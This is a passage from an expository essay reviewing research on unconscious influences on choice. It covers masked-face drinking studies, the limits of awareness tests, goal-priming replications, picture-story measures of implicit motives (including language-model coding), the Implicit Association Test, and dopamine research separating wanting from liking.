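In the coin experiment, this problem affects the six people selected at 50 milliseconds, but not the difference in force at 17 milliseconds, because that result includes everyone. The brain result is more vulnerable to it. The ventral pallidum showed no significant difference at 17 milliseconds, so the difference in the 24 selected cases probably depends largely on those six people.

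### Masked faces and a thirsty drinker

Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, studied drinking using a cue unrelated to the drink. They first asked 39 students how thirsty they were. The students then judged whether a series of neutral faces were male or female. Just before each neutral face, another face appeared for 16 milliseconds. These hidden faces were all happy for some students, all angry for others, and all neutral for the rest. After eight trials, the students could pour and drink as much of a lemon-lime drink as they liked.

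Very thirsty students poured about 79 ml after happy faces, 58 ml after neutral ones and 37 ml after angry ones. The table shows how much students drank at different levels of thirst. "High" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below the average.

| Thirst | After angry faces | After neutral faces | After happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 ml | 29 ml | 46 ml |
| Average | 23 ml | 27 ml | 32 ml |
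| Low | 34 ml | 26 ml | 17 ml |

Very thirsty students drank nearly four times as much after happy faces as after angry ones. This is a surprisingly large effect for eight flashes, but it is uncertain. The amounts are estimates from a line fitted to all 39 students, and with about 13 students per type of face, only a few in each group can have been very thirsty. Among students who were not thirsty, the difference was reversed but not significant. Across all students, the type of face made no significant difference to how much they poured or drank.

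A second study, with 29 students, measured how much they would pay for a can of the drink after one sip. Those who rated it straight away would pay 37 cents if they had seen happy faces and 19 cents if they had seen angry ones. Among the very thirsty, the estimates were 38 and 10 cents. The effect disappeared among students who filled in a mood questionnaire before rating the drink (33 and 34 cents). In both studies, a further round with faces of the opposite expression had no significant effect.

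The faces did not change the students' reported mood or, in the second study, how delicious or sweet they found the drink. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* interprets the results as a change in incentive salience, the pull of a reward, rather than in enjoyment. Winkielman and colleagues conclude that the faces set off an emotional reaction that the students did not feel. *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence* points out that they base this conclusion partly on other studies in which expressive faces caused emotion. Nobody measured the reaction separately from the drinking it is meant to explain.

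This kind of cue could mislead an observer in a way the coins could not. The hidden face gives a student no information about the drink, but an observer who recorded only the prices would conclude that some very thirsty students valued it almost four times as much as others did.

Later experiments in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words* support part of the finding. Happy faces and pleasant pictures again increased consumption compared with unpleasant ones, and the effect did not differ significantly between subliminal images and visible but unobtrusive ones. Words, however, tended to have the opposite effect. Winkielman and colleagues had predicted that many kinds of pleasant and unpleasant stimuli would have the same effect as faces, so their explanation needs at least some revision.

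### When a score near chance is not evidence of seeing nothing

Winkielman and colleagues gave each student 16 test trials to check that the faces had gone unseen. After each flash, the student chose which of two faces had appeared in it. Students chose correctly 51.6% of the time in the first study and 54% in the second. Neither figure was significantly above 50%, and the researchers took this to mean that students had not consciously recognised the faces.

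A non-significant result means only that the experimenters could not rule out guessing, and they may not have been able to rule out that students saw a fair number of the faces either. In the second study, 29 students made 16 choices each, 464 in total. If we treat these choices as independent, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, so the true rate of correct choices could plausibly be anywhere from 49.5% to 58.5%. Someone who clearly sees one face in six and guesses the rest will be right about 58% of the time, so the test can't rule out that a typical student saw one of the eight faces shown before the drink. Reducing the margin of error to one point would have required about 9,600 choices.

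Students who did better on this test were not more affected by the faces, but the test was too short to detect anything but a strong relationship. With only 16 choices, most people who see nothing will score between 6 and 10 by luck.

The coin experiment has a milder version of the problem. Participants made 60 guesses at each duration, and the usual test requires at least 38 correct to be significantly better than chance. Someone who sees enough to be right 60% of the time would miss that threshold about two times in three and be counted as unaware. The 24 selected cases averaged 51% correct, which makes undetected seeing less likely. However, on a measure of sensitivity that allows for a habit of favouring one answer, the plausible range extends to the equivalent of about 58% correct.

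A researcher who hopes to find an unconscious influence has an incentive to use a short test of awareness. Winkielman himself later raised this concern, with Shlomi Sher, in the exchange with Shanks and Newell.

### Words that set a goal

Words can also prime a goal, which means bringing it to mind so that it affects what a person does next. Bargh, Lee-Chai and colleagues (2001), in *The Automated Will*, reported five experiments in which they tried to activate a goal, either to do well or to cooperate, without participants knowing. Custers and Aarts (2010), in *The Unconscious Will*, describe how students worked on two seemingly unrelated word puzzles. For some students, the first puzzle contained words like "win" and "achieve", and these students did better on the second. When questioned at length afterwards, the students did not think the first puzzle had affected them.

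The students could read these words but apparently didn't notice their effect. This makes the experiments more relevant to ordinary choices than those with masked coins, since homes and offices are full of visible cues. Custers and Aarts list studies in which people competed harder when a leather briefcase was on the desk, spoke more softly after looking at a picture of a library, and cleaned their table more when the room smelled faintly of cleaning product.

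Unconscious motivation is hard to demonstrate partly because, as Custers and Aarts acknowledge, a student who reads "achieve" might consciously decide to try hard and later forget what prompted the decision. Newell and Shanks argue that such a decision would not be unconscious. They give the example of someone who orders spinach because they believe it is healthy, but has forgotten that their mother told them so. That person still knows why they chose spinach. Likewise, an observer would be right to say that the student wants to do well.

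Some researchers have therefore masked the words. Custers and Aarts report that masked words about achievement improved performance, and masked words about drinking made people drink more in a taste test. In most such studies, people who worked harder also reported more motivation, but the masked words did not change these reports. This is what one would expect if people inferred their motivation from their behaviour, though a single question asked afterwards is a weak test of what they felt at the time.

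Custers and Aarts suggest that a word could have this effect by bringing an outcome to mind, which prepares the actions that have led to it before. If the person associates the outcome with feeling good, bringing it to mind also signals that it is worth some effort. On this account, a word can affect when and how hard people pursue a goal they already find desirable, but it can't give them a new one.

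The experiments have not replicated well. Harris, Coburn and colleagues, in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated two of the experiments on achievement words. According to FORRT's *The automated will*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, their first attempt had 98 participants and found no effect, with the averages differing in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The second tested the original report that a five-minute delay made the effect stronger, and it also failed. The catalogue lists no other replication of the original study.

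In a related experiment, Bargh and two colleagues reported in 1996 that people walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words related to old age. The task primed an idea of old people rather than a goal, but the experiment became the best-known example of words changing behaviour unnoticed. Doyen and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, point out that only two replications existed by then, neither exact. When they timed the walk with infrared sensors, the effect disappeared. In a second experiment, participants slowed down only when the experimenters expected them to. This suggests that the experimenters' behaviour gave something away and influenced participants without their noticing.

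Reviews of the whole literature are more favourable. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten and colleagues, 2016) combined 133 studies of word primes and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. *Priming Behavior* (Dai and colleagues, 2023) found a similar average, 0.37, across 351 studies. In both reviews, the average effect remained after corrections for unpublished failures, but those corrections depend on assumptions about which results are missing. Both reviews also cover visible primes as well as masked ones. The failed replications are not decisive either, because a study that divides 98 people into two equal groups will miss a true effect of 0.35 about 60% of the time. The evidence fits a small average effect that varies greatly between experiments, and it doesn't establish that any particular word or object will have an effect.

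### What thousands of choices would show

If an effect of 0.35 standard deviations is real and applies to the crisps, then by a standard conversion it would raise the rate at which an indifferent person eats them from 50% to about 65%. An observer using the noisy-choice formula with T at 1 would then infer that the person values eating 0.63 above not eating. That is not far below the 0.85 inferred from the original ten evenings, so a modest influence present every evening could lead an observer to infer a sizeable preference that the person doesn't have.

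If it were present on only one evening in 20, the person would eat on about 50.8% of evenings, and the observer would infer a difference of 0.03. The observer would need about 16,000 evenings to distinguish this from indifference, and even then the error would be trivial.

Masked rewards and faces are much closer to the rare case. Outside a laboratory, hardly anything appears for 17 milliseconds between two masks. The faces changed how much people would pay only if they answered immediately, and Winkielman and colleagues showed only eight at a time because the brain's response fades with repetition. A learner that pooled thirsty and non-thirsty people might not detect any effect. If the cue is a reward that people want anyway, like the pound, even a lasting effect would mostly lead the learner to infer a real preference.

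An open bag on the table is in plain view every evening, so experiments on masked cues, whose effects were brief, provide little evidence about it. Goal-priming experiments are more relevant, but most measured one response soon after one exposure. To find out whether a familiar cue keeps biasing choices for months, researchers would have to vary it at random over that time and see whether behaviour changes with it.

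## Lasting motives and attitudes that differ from what people report

Some psychologists think that people have lasting motives that they cannot report, and that these shape their careers, friendships and leisure over many years. They measure these motives from stories that people make up. Other psychologists measure likes and dislikes from how quickly people press keys. The results often disagree with what people say about themselves, but that disagreement alone doesn't show that people don't know their own motives and attitudes.

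### Measuring a motive from made-up stories

Most of this research concerns three motives, which Schultheiss and Köllner (2021) define in *Implicit Motives* by what a person enjoys. People with a strong achievement motive enjoy mastering difficult tasks, those with a strong affiliation motive enjoy close and friendly contact, and those with a strong power motive enjoy having an effect on others. *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives* gives the example of a group discussion, which one person might enjoy for the chance to influence others and another for the chance to make friends. An observer who recorded only how much each person talked would miss this difference.

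The usual measure is the Picture Story Exercise. *Need for Affiliation as a Motivational Add-On for Leadership Behaviors* describes a version in which managers looked at six pictures for ten seconds each and had about four minutes to write a story about each one. The pictures included a ship's captain, a couple by a river and women in a laboratory. A trained coder then marks each sentence that expresses one of the motives, following David Winter's 1994 manual.

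Suppose someone writes this about the captain: "He described the storm so vividly that the passenger turned pale, and all the while he missed his daughter." The coder would mark the sentence for power because the captain has a strong effect on someone else. They would also mark it for affiliation because Winter's rules, as *Implicit Motives and Men's Perceived Constraint in Fatherhood* summarises them, count sadness about a separation. They would not mark it for achievement because nobody in it is trying to do anything well, though a wish to make the crossing faster than ever before would have counted. The coder adds up the marks for each motive, usually adjusts for the length of the stories, and treats a high total as a sign of a strong motive.

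The totals are small. In *Implicit motives predict affective responses to emotional expressions*, participants wrote about 919 words on eight pictures, and coders found on average five images of power, six of affiliation and seven of achievement. One more image of power would have raised a writer's power score by about a third of a standard deviation.

Researchers chose which images to count by arousing a motive in some people and comparing their stories with those of people in a neutral state. Schultheiss and Köllner describe how Winter had some people hear charismatic speeches and others travel reports, while another researcher collected stories from people at a party and people in a classroom. Images that were more common after the arousing experience went into the manual. This is good evidence that the stories respond to temporarily aroused motives, but it doesn't show that someone who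 writes many such images on an ordinary day has a lasting motive of the same kind.

### The claim that there are two kinds of motive

David McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger argued in 1989 that picture stories measure implicit motives, while questionnaires measure a different kind, the motives people ascribe to themselves. They called these "self-attributed" motives, and others call them explicit. In their view, implicit motives predict what people do spontaneously over long periods, whereas self-attributed motives predict immediate, deliberate choices in structured situations, such as when people are asked what they would like to do. For example, someone who says that achievement matters to them might sign up for a difficult evening course, while someone whose stories are full of achievement might spend years improving a bread recipe without deciding to.

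Implicit and self-attributed motives both energise and direct behaviour, so both deserve to be called motives (Thrash and Elliot, 2002). It is therefore a mistake to shorten the claim to "implicit motives predict behaviour better". Illinois State University's lecture notes, *Self-Attributed and Implicit Motives*, criticise a textbook for doing so.

The idea grew out of an unexpected early result. According to *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?*, a chapter in a 1992 handbook edited by Charles Smith, researchers expected a motive to help people learn, as hunger helps a rat learn a maze. Higher achievement scores from stories went with better learning, but a stronger stated desire to achieve did not. A 1955 study also found that the two measures were uncorrelated and went with different behaviour.

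Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, pooled the later research, covering 56 samples and 6,151 people. The average correlation between the two kinds of measure was 0.13 after correction for measurement error. It was 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation and 0.04 for power, the last not significantly different from zero. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.13 means that someone who scores above average on the questionnaire has about a 54% chance of scoring above average on the stories, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

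Even a correlation of 0.13 may be too high, since older studies tended to report larger ones. Köllner and Schultheiss suspect that researchers once hoped to replace the laborious story-based measures with questionnaires, and mostly published studies in which the two kinds of measure agreed.

McClelland's theory predicts a correlation near zero between picture-story and questionnaire scores, but so does the theory that picture stories measure nothing. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the story scores predict behaviour. William Spangler reviewed 105 articles on achievement in *Validity of Questionnaire and TAT Measures of Need for Achievement* (1992) and found that both stories and questionnaires predicted outcomes, with somewhat larger correlations for the stories on average. The stories did best with outcomes such as career success, when the work itself offered a challenge,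 while the questionnaires did best when other people encouraged or rewarded achievement. McClelland and his colleagues described roughly this pattern, but the review covers only one of the three motives.

Schultheiss and Köllner list many findings that fit this idea. People with high achievement scores often do well running their own businesses if they keep full control and can follow the results, for example by checking the daily cash flow. They tend to do poorly as managers, who have to delegate and compromise. So the score seems to predict how much effort people make when a task offers the kind of satisfaction they like, but it does not predict success in general. An employer who saw only the poor manager could easily conclude that the person had no ambition.

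*Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* supports the other half of the claim, about deliberate choices. Among 309 people in Germany and the United States, those who ascribed a motive to themselves also tended to commit to goals of that kind. Participants' story scores were largely unrelated to their goals. But people listed their goals themselves, so the first result may partly show that one self-description agrees with another.

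Onlookers may also pick up mainly what people believe about themselves. In *Motive Perception at First Impressions*, thirty strangers watched films of people in a short, casual conversation and judged each person on three motives. The judgements of all three were linked to what the people filmed had said about themselves. An observer who relies on brief impressions could therefore repeat people's mistakes about their own motives.

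### Whether the scores are too unreliable to use

Critics have long complained that picture-story scores change too much from one occasion to the next. *Implicit motives predict affective responses to emotional expressions* reports that the correlation between two sets of scores falls from 0.71 after one day to 0.25 after ten years. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who scores above average today has about a 75% chance of scoring above average tomorrow, and about a 58% chance in ten years.

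The stories themselves must differ, because poor coding can't be the main reason. The supplement to a 2025 paper on machine coding, *Automatic Implicit Motives Codings are at Least as Accurate as Humans'*, collects earlier figures for agreement between human coders, which average 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Someone who wrote about a quarrel last week may feel they should write about something else this week, even though their motives are the same. For related reasons, Köllner and Schultheiss say that researchers should not judge the exercise, as they would a questionnaire, by how well scores from different pictures agree. A picture of a boxer and one of a couple by a river prompt different stories, and each may bring out only some of a person's motives. Over ten years, the motives may also have changed.

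These replies explain why scores vary, but they don't make a single person's score more trustworthy. They do help with averages over many people. Random errors make the relationship between scores and behaviour look weaker, and they can't produce a consistent relationship where there is none, so Spangler's results would be hard to explain if the scores were pure noise.

Unreliability is also a poor explanation of why stories and questionnaires disagree. The usual formula is:

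observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of stories × reliability of questionnaire)

Before correcting for measurement error, Köllner and Schultheiss found an average correlation of 0.095. The questionnaires had a reliability of about 0.75. If the true correlation between the two measures were 0.8, the stories would need a reliability of about 0.02 to produce a correlation that low. Even if the stories' reliability is 0.25, the ten-year figure and the least favourable estimate above, the true correlation is only 0.22. Köllner and Schultheiss based their correction mostly on agreement between coders, which ignores changes in the stories, so the true correlation could be somewhat larger than their corrected figure of 0.13, but it would still be small.

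### Scoring motives with language models

Coding takes a long time, and researchers have tried to automate it since the 1960s. Early programs counted words, but a sentence can express a wish for friendship without using any particular word. Language models do much better. In *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'*, Nilsson and colleagues (2025) trained models on 85,028 sentences that experts had coded. On new material, agreement between the models and human coders about each person's total was between 0.85 and 0.89. Three other people then recoded sentences on which the models and the original coders strongly disagreed, and they agreed with the models in 85% of cases. The models reduced coding time by more than 99%.

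Pang, Ring and Huang (2026) report correlations near or above 0.85 between another model's scores and the hand coding of the examples in Winter's manual. In *Motivational Computing* (2026), Ring says they trained the model on more than 350,000 sentences, but that it still scores idioms and metaphors poorly. He advises researchers to keep checking its scores by hand, especially for kinds of text that were not in its training data.

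The models also disagree with each other. In *Comparing automated Implicit Motive models*, Ring (2026) tested three of them on 1,358 sentences from the manual. His own group's model had correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 with the correct codes, depending on the motive. The other two, one from Nilsson's group and one from *Automatically Coding Implicit Motives in Picture Story Exercises*, had correlations of 0.59 to 0.71. One sentence from the manual, in which people laugh at the memory of a woman pushing the narrator through the ice, should be coded for both power and affiliation. Ring's model found both, another found only power, and the third found neither. Ring has a stake in the outcome, and the test measures only agreement with one manual, so the ranking may not hold for other texts.

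A model that agrees perfectly with human coders would remove the inconsistency between coders, but the person would still write different stories next week. Automatic coding might help with that indirectly by letting researchers collect many more stories from each person. It also makes it easy to look for motives in text written for other purposes. *Who We Are, Where We Are* (2026), a study of mental health, uses the models from Nilsson's group to infer motives from participants' language. However, the arousal experiments that justify the coding used stories about pictures, and a message that mentions a friend may only report an event, such as the friend coming to dinner, rather than express a motive.

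### Feeling better when goals match motives

If story scores reveal what people enjoy, people should feel better when they progress towards goals that fit their scores. Joachim Brunstein, Oliver Schultheiss and Ruth Grässmann tested this in two field studies, published as *Personal Goals and Emotional Well-Being* (1998). Students named their personal goals, wrote stories about pictures and reported how they felt over time. Progress towards goals that matched their implicit motives was associated with greater well-being, but progress towards other goals did not have the same benefit. Students who were strongly committed to goals that did not match tended to feel worse.

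The students reported both their progress and their mood, so cheerful students may have exaggerated their progress. But that would link progress with mood for all goals, and there is no obvious reason why the link should depend on what a student had written about a ship's captain. This makes the result better evidence than a simple correlation between motives and happiness would be. The result also suggests that people sometimes choose goals they will not enjoy reaching, perhaps because they are mistaken about what they like.

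Schultheiss (2013), in *Are implicit motives revealed in mere words?*, estimated motives by counting words in stories. These scores, combined with progress towards personal goals, again predicted emotional well-being. This evidence is not fully independent of the original study, since Schultheiss worked on both. *Motivational Incongruence and Well-Being at the Workplace* links burnout and physical symptoms to a poor fit between employees' implicit motives and their work.

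None of these studies assigned people to goals at random, so something other than the match, such as more supportive friends, could explain why students who pursue matching goals are better off. Even so, the well-being results suggest that a person's chosen goals, which economists would normally take at face value, can be a worse guide to what will satisfy the person than a set of stories. Whether what satisfies people should count as what they want is a separate question.

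### The Implicit Association Test

Attitude researchers approached the same problem differently. The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures how easily people link two things, usually by how fast they sort words or pictures. In a test about crisps and fruit, a person might press the left key for crisps or pleasant words and the right key for fruit or unpleasant words. Later the pairing changes, so that crisps share a key with unpleasant words. Someone who likes crisps more than fruit should respond faster with the first pairing.

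The usual score, called D, divides the difference in average speed by how much the person's response times vary:

D = (average time with crisps and unpleasant words together − average time with crisps and pleasant words together) / standard deviation of the response times

If the averages are 850 and 750 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 250, D is 100/250, or 0.4, which researchers commonly label a moderate preference for crisps. The score is relative, so it would be the same whether the person loved crisps or merely disliked fruit. The full procedure also discards very slow responses and people who respond too fast to be reading.

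When people take the test twice, their scores correlate at about 0.5, so someone who scores above average the first time has about a one in three chance of scoring below average the second time. The test may be good enough for comparing large groups, but it is a weak basis for telling one person what they feel. Replication Index, a blog critical of the test, faults the website Project Implicit for not warning users that a surprising result may be due to measurement error.

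Researchers have argued most about whether IAT scores predict behaviour, particularly discrimination. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Frederick Oswald and colleagues, 2013) found an average correlation of about 0.15 between scores and behaviour, and concluded that the test did no better than asking people about their attitudes. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Benedek Kurdi and colleagues, 2019) combined 217 research reports with more than 36,000 participants and found an average correlation of about 0.10. With a correlation that small, someone who scores above average on the test has about a 53% chance of also being above average on the behaviour measured, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

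Kurdi and colleagues caution against relying on any single average because results varied so much between studies. The formula for reliability also implies that a true correlation of 0.3 will look like 0.15 if both the test and the measure of behaviour have a reliability of 0.5. A weak relationship with one act in a laboratory might also matter if it affected thousands of decisions. But these points only make a stronger relationship possible and don't show that an implicit attitude causes the behaviour.

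An experiment can test whether a hidden attitude drives behaviour by changing the attitude and seeing whether behaviour changes too. Patrick Forscher, Calvin Lai and colleagues reviewed 492 such studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (2019). They found that the procedures could change scores on implicit measures, though often only slightly. Behaviour changed very little, and the changes in scores did not explain the changes in behaviour. If scores on the Implicit Association Test reflected a hidden attitude that directly drove behaviour, one would expect scores and behaviour to change together. However, most of the studies used a single short session, and a lasting change in attitude might have more effect. Many procedures may also have changed how people approached the test without changing their attitudes.

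### People can predict their own scores

Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji helped to launch this research in 1995 with a definition of implicit attitudes that assumed people could not identify them by looking inward. The assumption persists in *Are questionable research practices considered a successful career strategy?*, which uses an IAT to study researchers' attitudes and describes implicit associations as mostly inaccessible to the people who hold them. Gawronski (2019) points out that such claims often rest on how the tests work. People must know their attitude to report it on a questionnaire. An IAT does not require this knowledge, but people may still have it.

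In 2014 Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their results on Implicit Association Tests about five social groups before taking them. The predictions were surprisingly accurate. It made no difference whether the researchers described implicit attitudes as people's true feelings or as associations they had learned from their culture.

Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, later combined 17 exact replications, and participants predicted the pattern of their scores in every one. Within each person, the relationship between predictions and scores averaged 0.44, where 0 would mean the predictions were useless. Hahn's group had run or closely supervised all 17, so replications by sceptics would be stronger evidence.

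Participants could predict their scores well without looking inward, by guessing that most people have a certain bias and assuming that they share it. *Awareness of implicit attitudes reexamined* raises this objection, noting that past tests all used targets, such as racial groups, that participants already knew a good deal about. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, partly answer it. They had participants predict their scores on five tests of gender stereotypes, and compared these predictions with those of randomly chosen other participants and with the typical pattern of scores. Shared knowledge explained some of the accuracy, but people's own predictions were significantly more accurate. Morris and colleagues found much the same when they compared people's accounts of their choices with those of paid outsiders.

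Goedderz and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness and Calibration*, found that people predicted the pattern of their scores for five pairs of foods about as well as they did for social groups. People's tastes in food differ more than their biases about well-known groups, so it would be harder to predict the food scores by guessing what everyone likes.

According to Goedderz (2023), the same participants who correctly predict the pattern of their scores still tend to underestimate and mislabel them, and people are often surprised by their feedback. Goedderz and Hahn found that people described a bias as "mild" when they would have called an equally large preference between foods "moderate" or "strong". People seem to notice their reactions, but they may avoid harsh words for them or not know how large a reaction has to be before researchers call it strong.

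"Implicit" therefore describes how a researcher measures an attitude, and perhaps how quickly the attitude comes to mind, not whether the person is conscious of it. The person with a D of 0.4 for crisps may be well aware of being drawn to them, and researchers would still call the attitude implicit.

### What a low correlation can show about a hidden motive

People's scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) don't agree closely with the attitudes they report. Köllner and Schultheiss cite a review of 126 studies in which the average correlation was 0.24. If people can predict their IAT scores, this low correlation needs an explanation.

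Part of the answer is that the correlation compares people with each other. Suppose Ann and Ben take IATs that compare chocolate, crisps and celery with plain bread. Ann scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and describes her preferences as moderate, mild and absent. Ben scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and describes his as strong, moderate and mild. Both rank the foods in the same order as their scores do. Yet for each food Ben reports a stronger preference than Ann and gets a lower score, so a comparison of the two on crisps alone would show reports and scores going in opposite directions. If a preference is a ranking, Ann and Ben both know their preferences and just use words differently.

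People may also have the information but not consult it when they fill in a questionnaire. In *Facing one's implicit biases*, Hahn and Gawronski asked some participants to predict their IAT scores for pictures of minority groups. Afterwards, these participants reported preferences closer to their scores and were more willing to admit bias. Prompting them to notice their reactions would have had little effect if they had been unable to do so. Shame could also produce a low correlation between reported preferences and IAT scores, since people may know about an attitude and decide not to mention it.

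A low correlation between picture-story tests and questionnaires shows that researchers can't use one as a substitute for the other. But it doesn't show which measure is closer to what a person wants, or that the person is unaware of anything. It doesn't even show that a hidden motive exists, because a useless test would also correlate poorly with what people report.

Picture-story scores change when researchers arouse a motive, and they predict some behaviour and feelings better than self-reports do. This supports the view that the stories measure a motive, but gives much less support to the view that people are unaware of it. Köllner and Schultheiss acknowledge that questionnaires usually ask about general tendencies while the stories record responses to particular scenes, which may explain why the results differ. One study found more agreement when the questionnaires matched the stories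 more closely, but others did not. A more direct test of awareness would copy Hahn's method and ask people to predict which motive will appear most often in their stories. If most people predicted correctly, the achievement, affiliation and power motives would be implicit only in the sense that IAT attitudes are.

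## Pursuing without enjoying, and acting from habit

Pursuit and enjoyment depend on partly separate systems in the brain, so an animal or a person can work hard for something that brings little pleasure. People also repeat some actions out of habit after they no longer value the result. Someone who recorded only their choices could therefore wrongly conclude that they enjoy what they pursue. Research on implicit motives largely assumes that they do.

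### Separating pursuit from enjoyment in rats

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson use the term incentive salience for the pull of a reward or its cue on behaviour. They also call it "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from ordinary wanting, which depends on how good someone expects a thing to be. The pull can be strong even when the person expects little from the reward. They call the pleasure of having the reward liking.

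In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain, produced the pleasure of food and drugs. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recount the experiments that changed their minds. The experiments used rats' facial expressions to measure how much they liked a taste. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Experimenters can see these reactions even in a rat that never looks for food.

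Drugs that block dopamine did not change how rats reacted to sweetness. Experimenters then destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain regions involved in reward and movement. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued anything of their own accord, but they still licked their lips when someone put a sweet solution in their mouths. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, which suggests that their reactions were more than a fixed reflex. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without making them seem to like it more.

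In a later experiment, researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, which can activate the same system, whenever a rat came across a rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two touches, but these rats kept touching it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. An observer who inferred their preferences from their choices would conclude that they enjoyed the shocks. When the researchers paired the stimulation with sugar instead, rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and when they paired it with cocaine, rats did the reverse.

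Very few people have their amygdala stimulated by an electrode or a laser, so the shock rod experiment shows only that wanting and liking can separate this completely. Robinson and Berridge think this may happen in a few extreme cases of human addiction. They argue that people more often like what they pursue, but pursue it much more than their liking would explain.

### Addiction and Parkinson's medication

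Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems more reactive to drugs and their cues. The change can last for years, and it makes people want the drug more without making them enjoy it more. This would explain why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended, often when they return to places where they took the drug. The theory applies only to vulnerable people, and among those who try heroin, for example, 25–40% become addicted.

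In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol problem reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. This fits the theory, but people who already rate their liking near the top of the scale have little room to report an increase.

Patients with Parkinson's disease provide better evidence that changing dopamine changes what people pursue, because the disease depletes dopamine and the treatment acts on it. Unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to misuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions, yet even those who seem indifferent to rewards give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes. But up to 45% of patients who take medicines that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or pursuit of sex. Some patients treated with L-dopa, which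 raises dopamine, crave far more of it than their doctors prescribed, without necessarily liking it more than other patients do. In these patients, the amount of dopamine that L-dopa released correlated with how compulsively they wanted the drug, but not with how much they liked it.

If someone develops a gambling habit when they start a new medicine, the habit would be a poor guide to what they wanted before taking it or would want after stopping. The urge to gamble is still a real motive, and the person may plan carefully to satisfy it.

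Robinson and Berridge are defending their own theory. George Koob and colleagues argue instead that addicted people take drugs mainly to relieve withdrawal and other distress. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but object that people also relapse when they are not in distress, and that cocaine can be addictive even though its withdrawal symptoms are often mild. The two explanations can both apply, since withdrawal may itself make drug cues more attractive. The difference matters to an observer because someone who takes a drug for relief is pursuing something they have reason to value, even if they get no pleasure from it.

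### A felt craving and an unnoticed pull

People with a craving usually know they have it, even if they didn't notice the cue that triggered it or didn't realise that the cue had affected them. They may also not notice that they enjoy a drink less than their pursuit of it would suggest. Many people with an addiction do notice this, and say they want to stop.

Robinson and Berridge also cite cases in which people seem to have felt no craving at all, including the study in which masked faces changed how much thirsty students drank. In another study, cocaine users chose between a button that delivered a very low dose of cocaine and one that delivered salt water. They reported no effect from either, yet pressed the cocaine button more. According to Marian Fischman, who studied them, they often insisted that they were trying both equally. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine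 that they thought was a placebo, but not for a real placebo.

These people misdescribed what they had been choosing, which is more striking than being unable to say why they chose it. But the result need not involve incentive salience. A drug could produce the same number of presses by strengthening the habit of pressing one button, without making the button attractive.

### Cues that make an animal work harder

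If a cue can motivate behaviour by itself, it should increase effort even when the effort earns nothing extra. In one test, rats first learn that pressing a lever brings sugar, and separately that a sound signals sugar. The experimenters then play the sound when the lever no longer delivers anything. The rats press in bursts during the sound, which lasts about 30 seconds, and slow down when it stops. An injection of amphetamine into a reward region of the brain makes these bursts larger but does not change how often the rats press between sounds.

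People also respond to such cues. In one experiment they could press one key for popcorn and another for M&M's, and a picture they had learned to associate with popcorn made them favour the popcorn key. This shows that a cue can affect which reward people work for, but it does not show whether a cue can affect how hard they work. The volunteers who squeezed a grip for pounds and pennies worked harder for a pound, but the coin was both the cue and the reward, so the result does not show whether a cue alone can increase effort.

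### Multiplying or shifting the learned value of a cue

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned these ideas into a formula. They start from standard reinforcement learning, in which an animal gradually learns a value V for a cue from the rewards that follow it. They then add a factor, κ (kappa), for the animal's present bodily state, which can act in either of two ways:

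pull of the cue = κ × V

pull of the cue = V + log κ

When the bodily state is the same as during learning, κ is 1 and the pull equals the learned value. Hunger, stress or a drug can raise κ above 1, and a large meal can bring it below 1. Each appetite has its own κ, so hunger makes cues for food more attractive, but not cues for water.

Suppose the person on the sofa has learned that eating crisps is worth 0.85 more than not eating them, and this matches how much they enjoy it. With κ at 1 and T at 1, the noisy-choice formula predicts that they will eat crisps on 70% of evenings. During a stressful month κ rises to 2, so the pull doubles to about 1.69 and the rate rises to 84%. They enjoy each crisp as much as before, but an observer using the usual formula would infer that they now valued crisps twice as much.

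The second version, which adds log κ, covers cases in which something unpleasant becomes attractive. Suppose a rat has learned a value of −1.3 for a sound that announces a very salty liquid. Multiplying by any positive κ leaves that value negative. But if the rat runs short of salt and κ rises to 5, adding the natural logarithm of 5 (1.61) raises the value to +0.31, and the sound attracts the rat. This version also keeps several salty liquids in the same order of value as they go from bad to good, whereas multiplying by a negative number would reverse the order.

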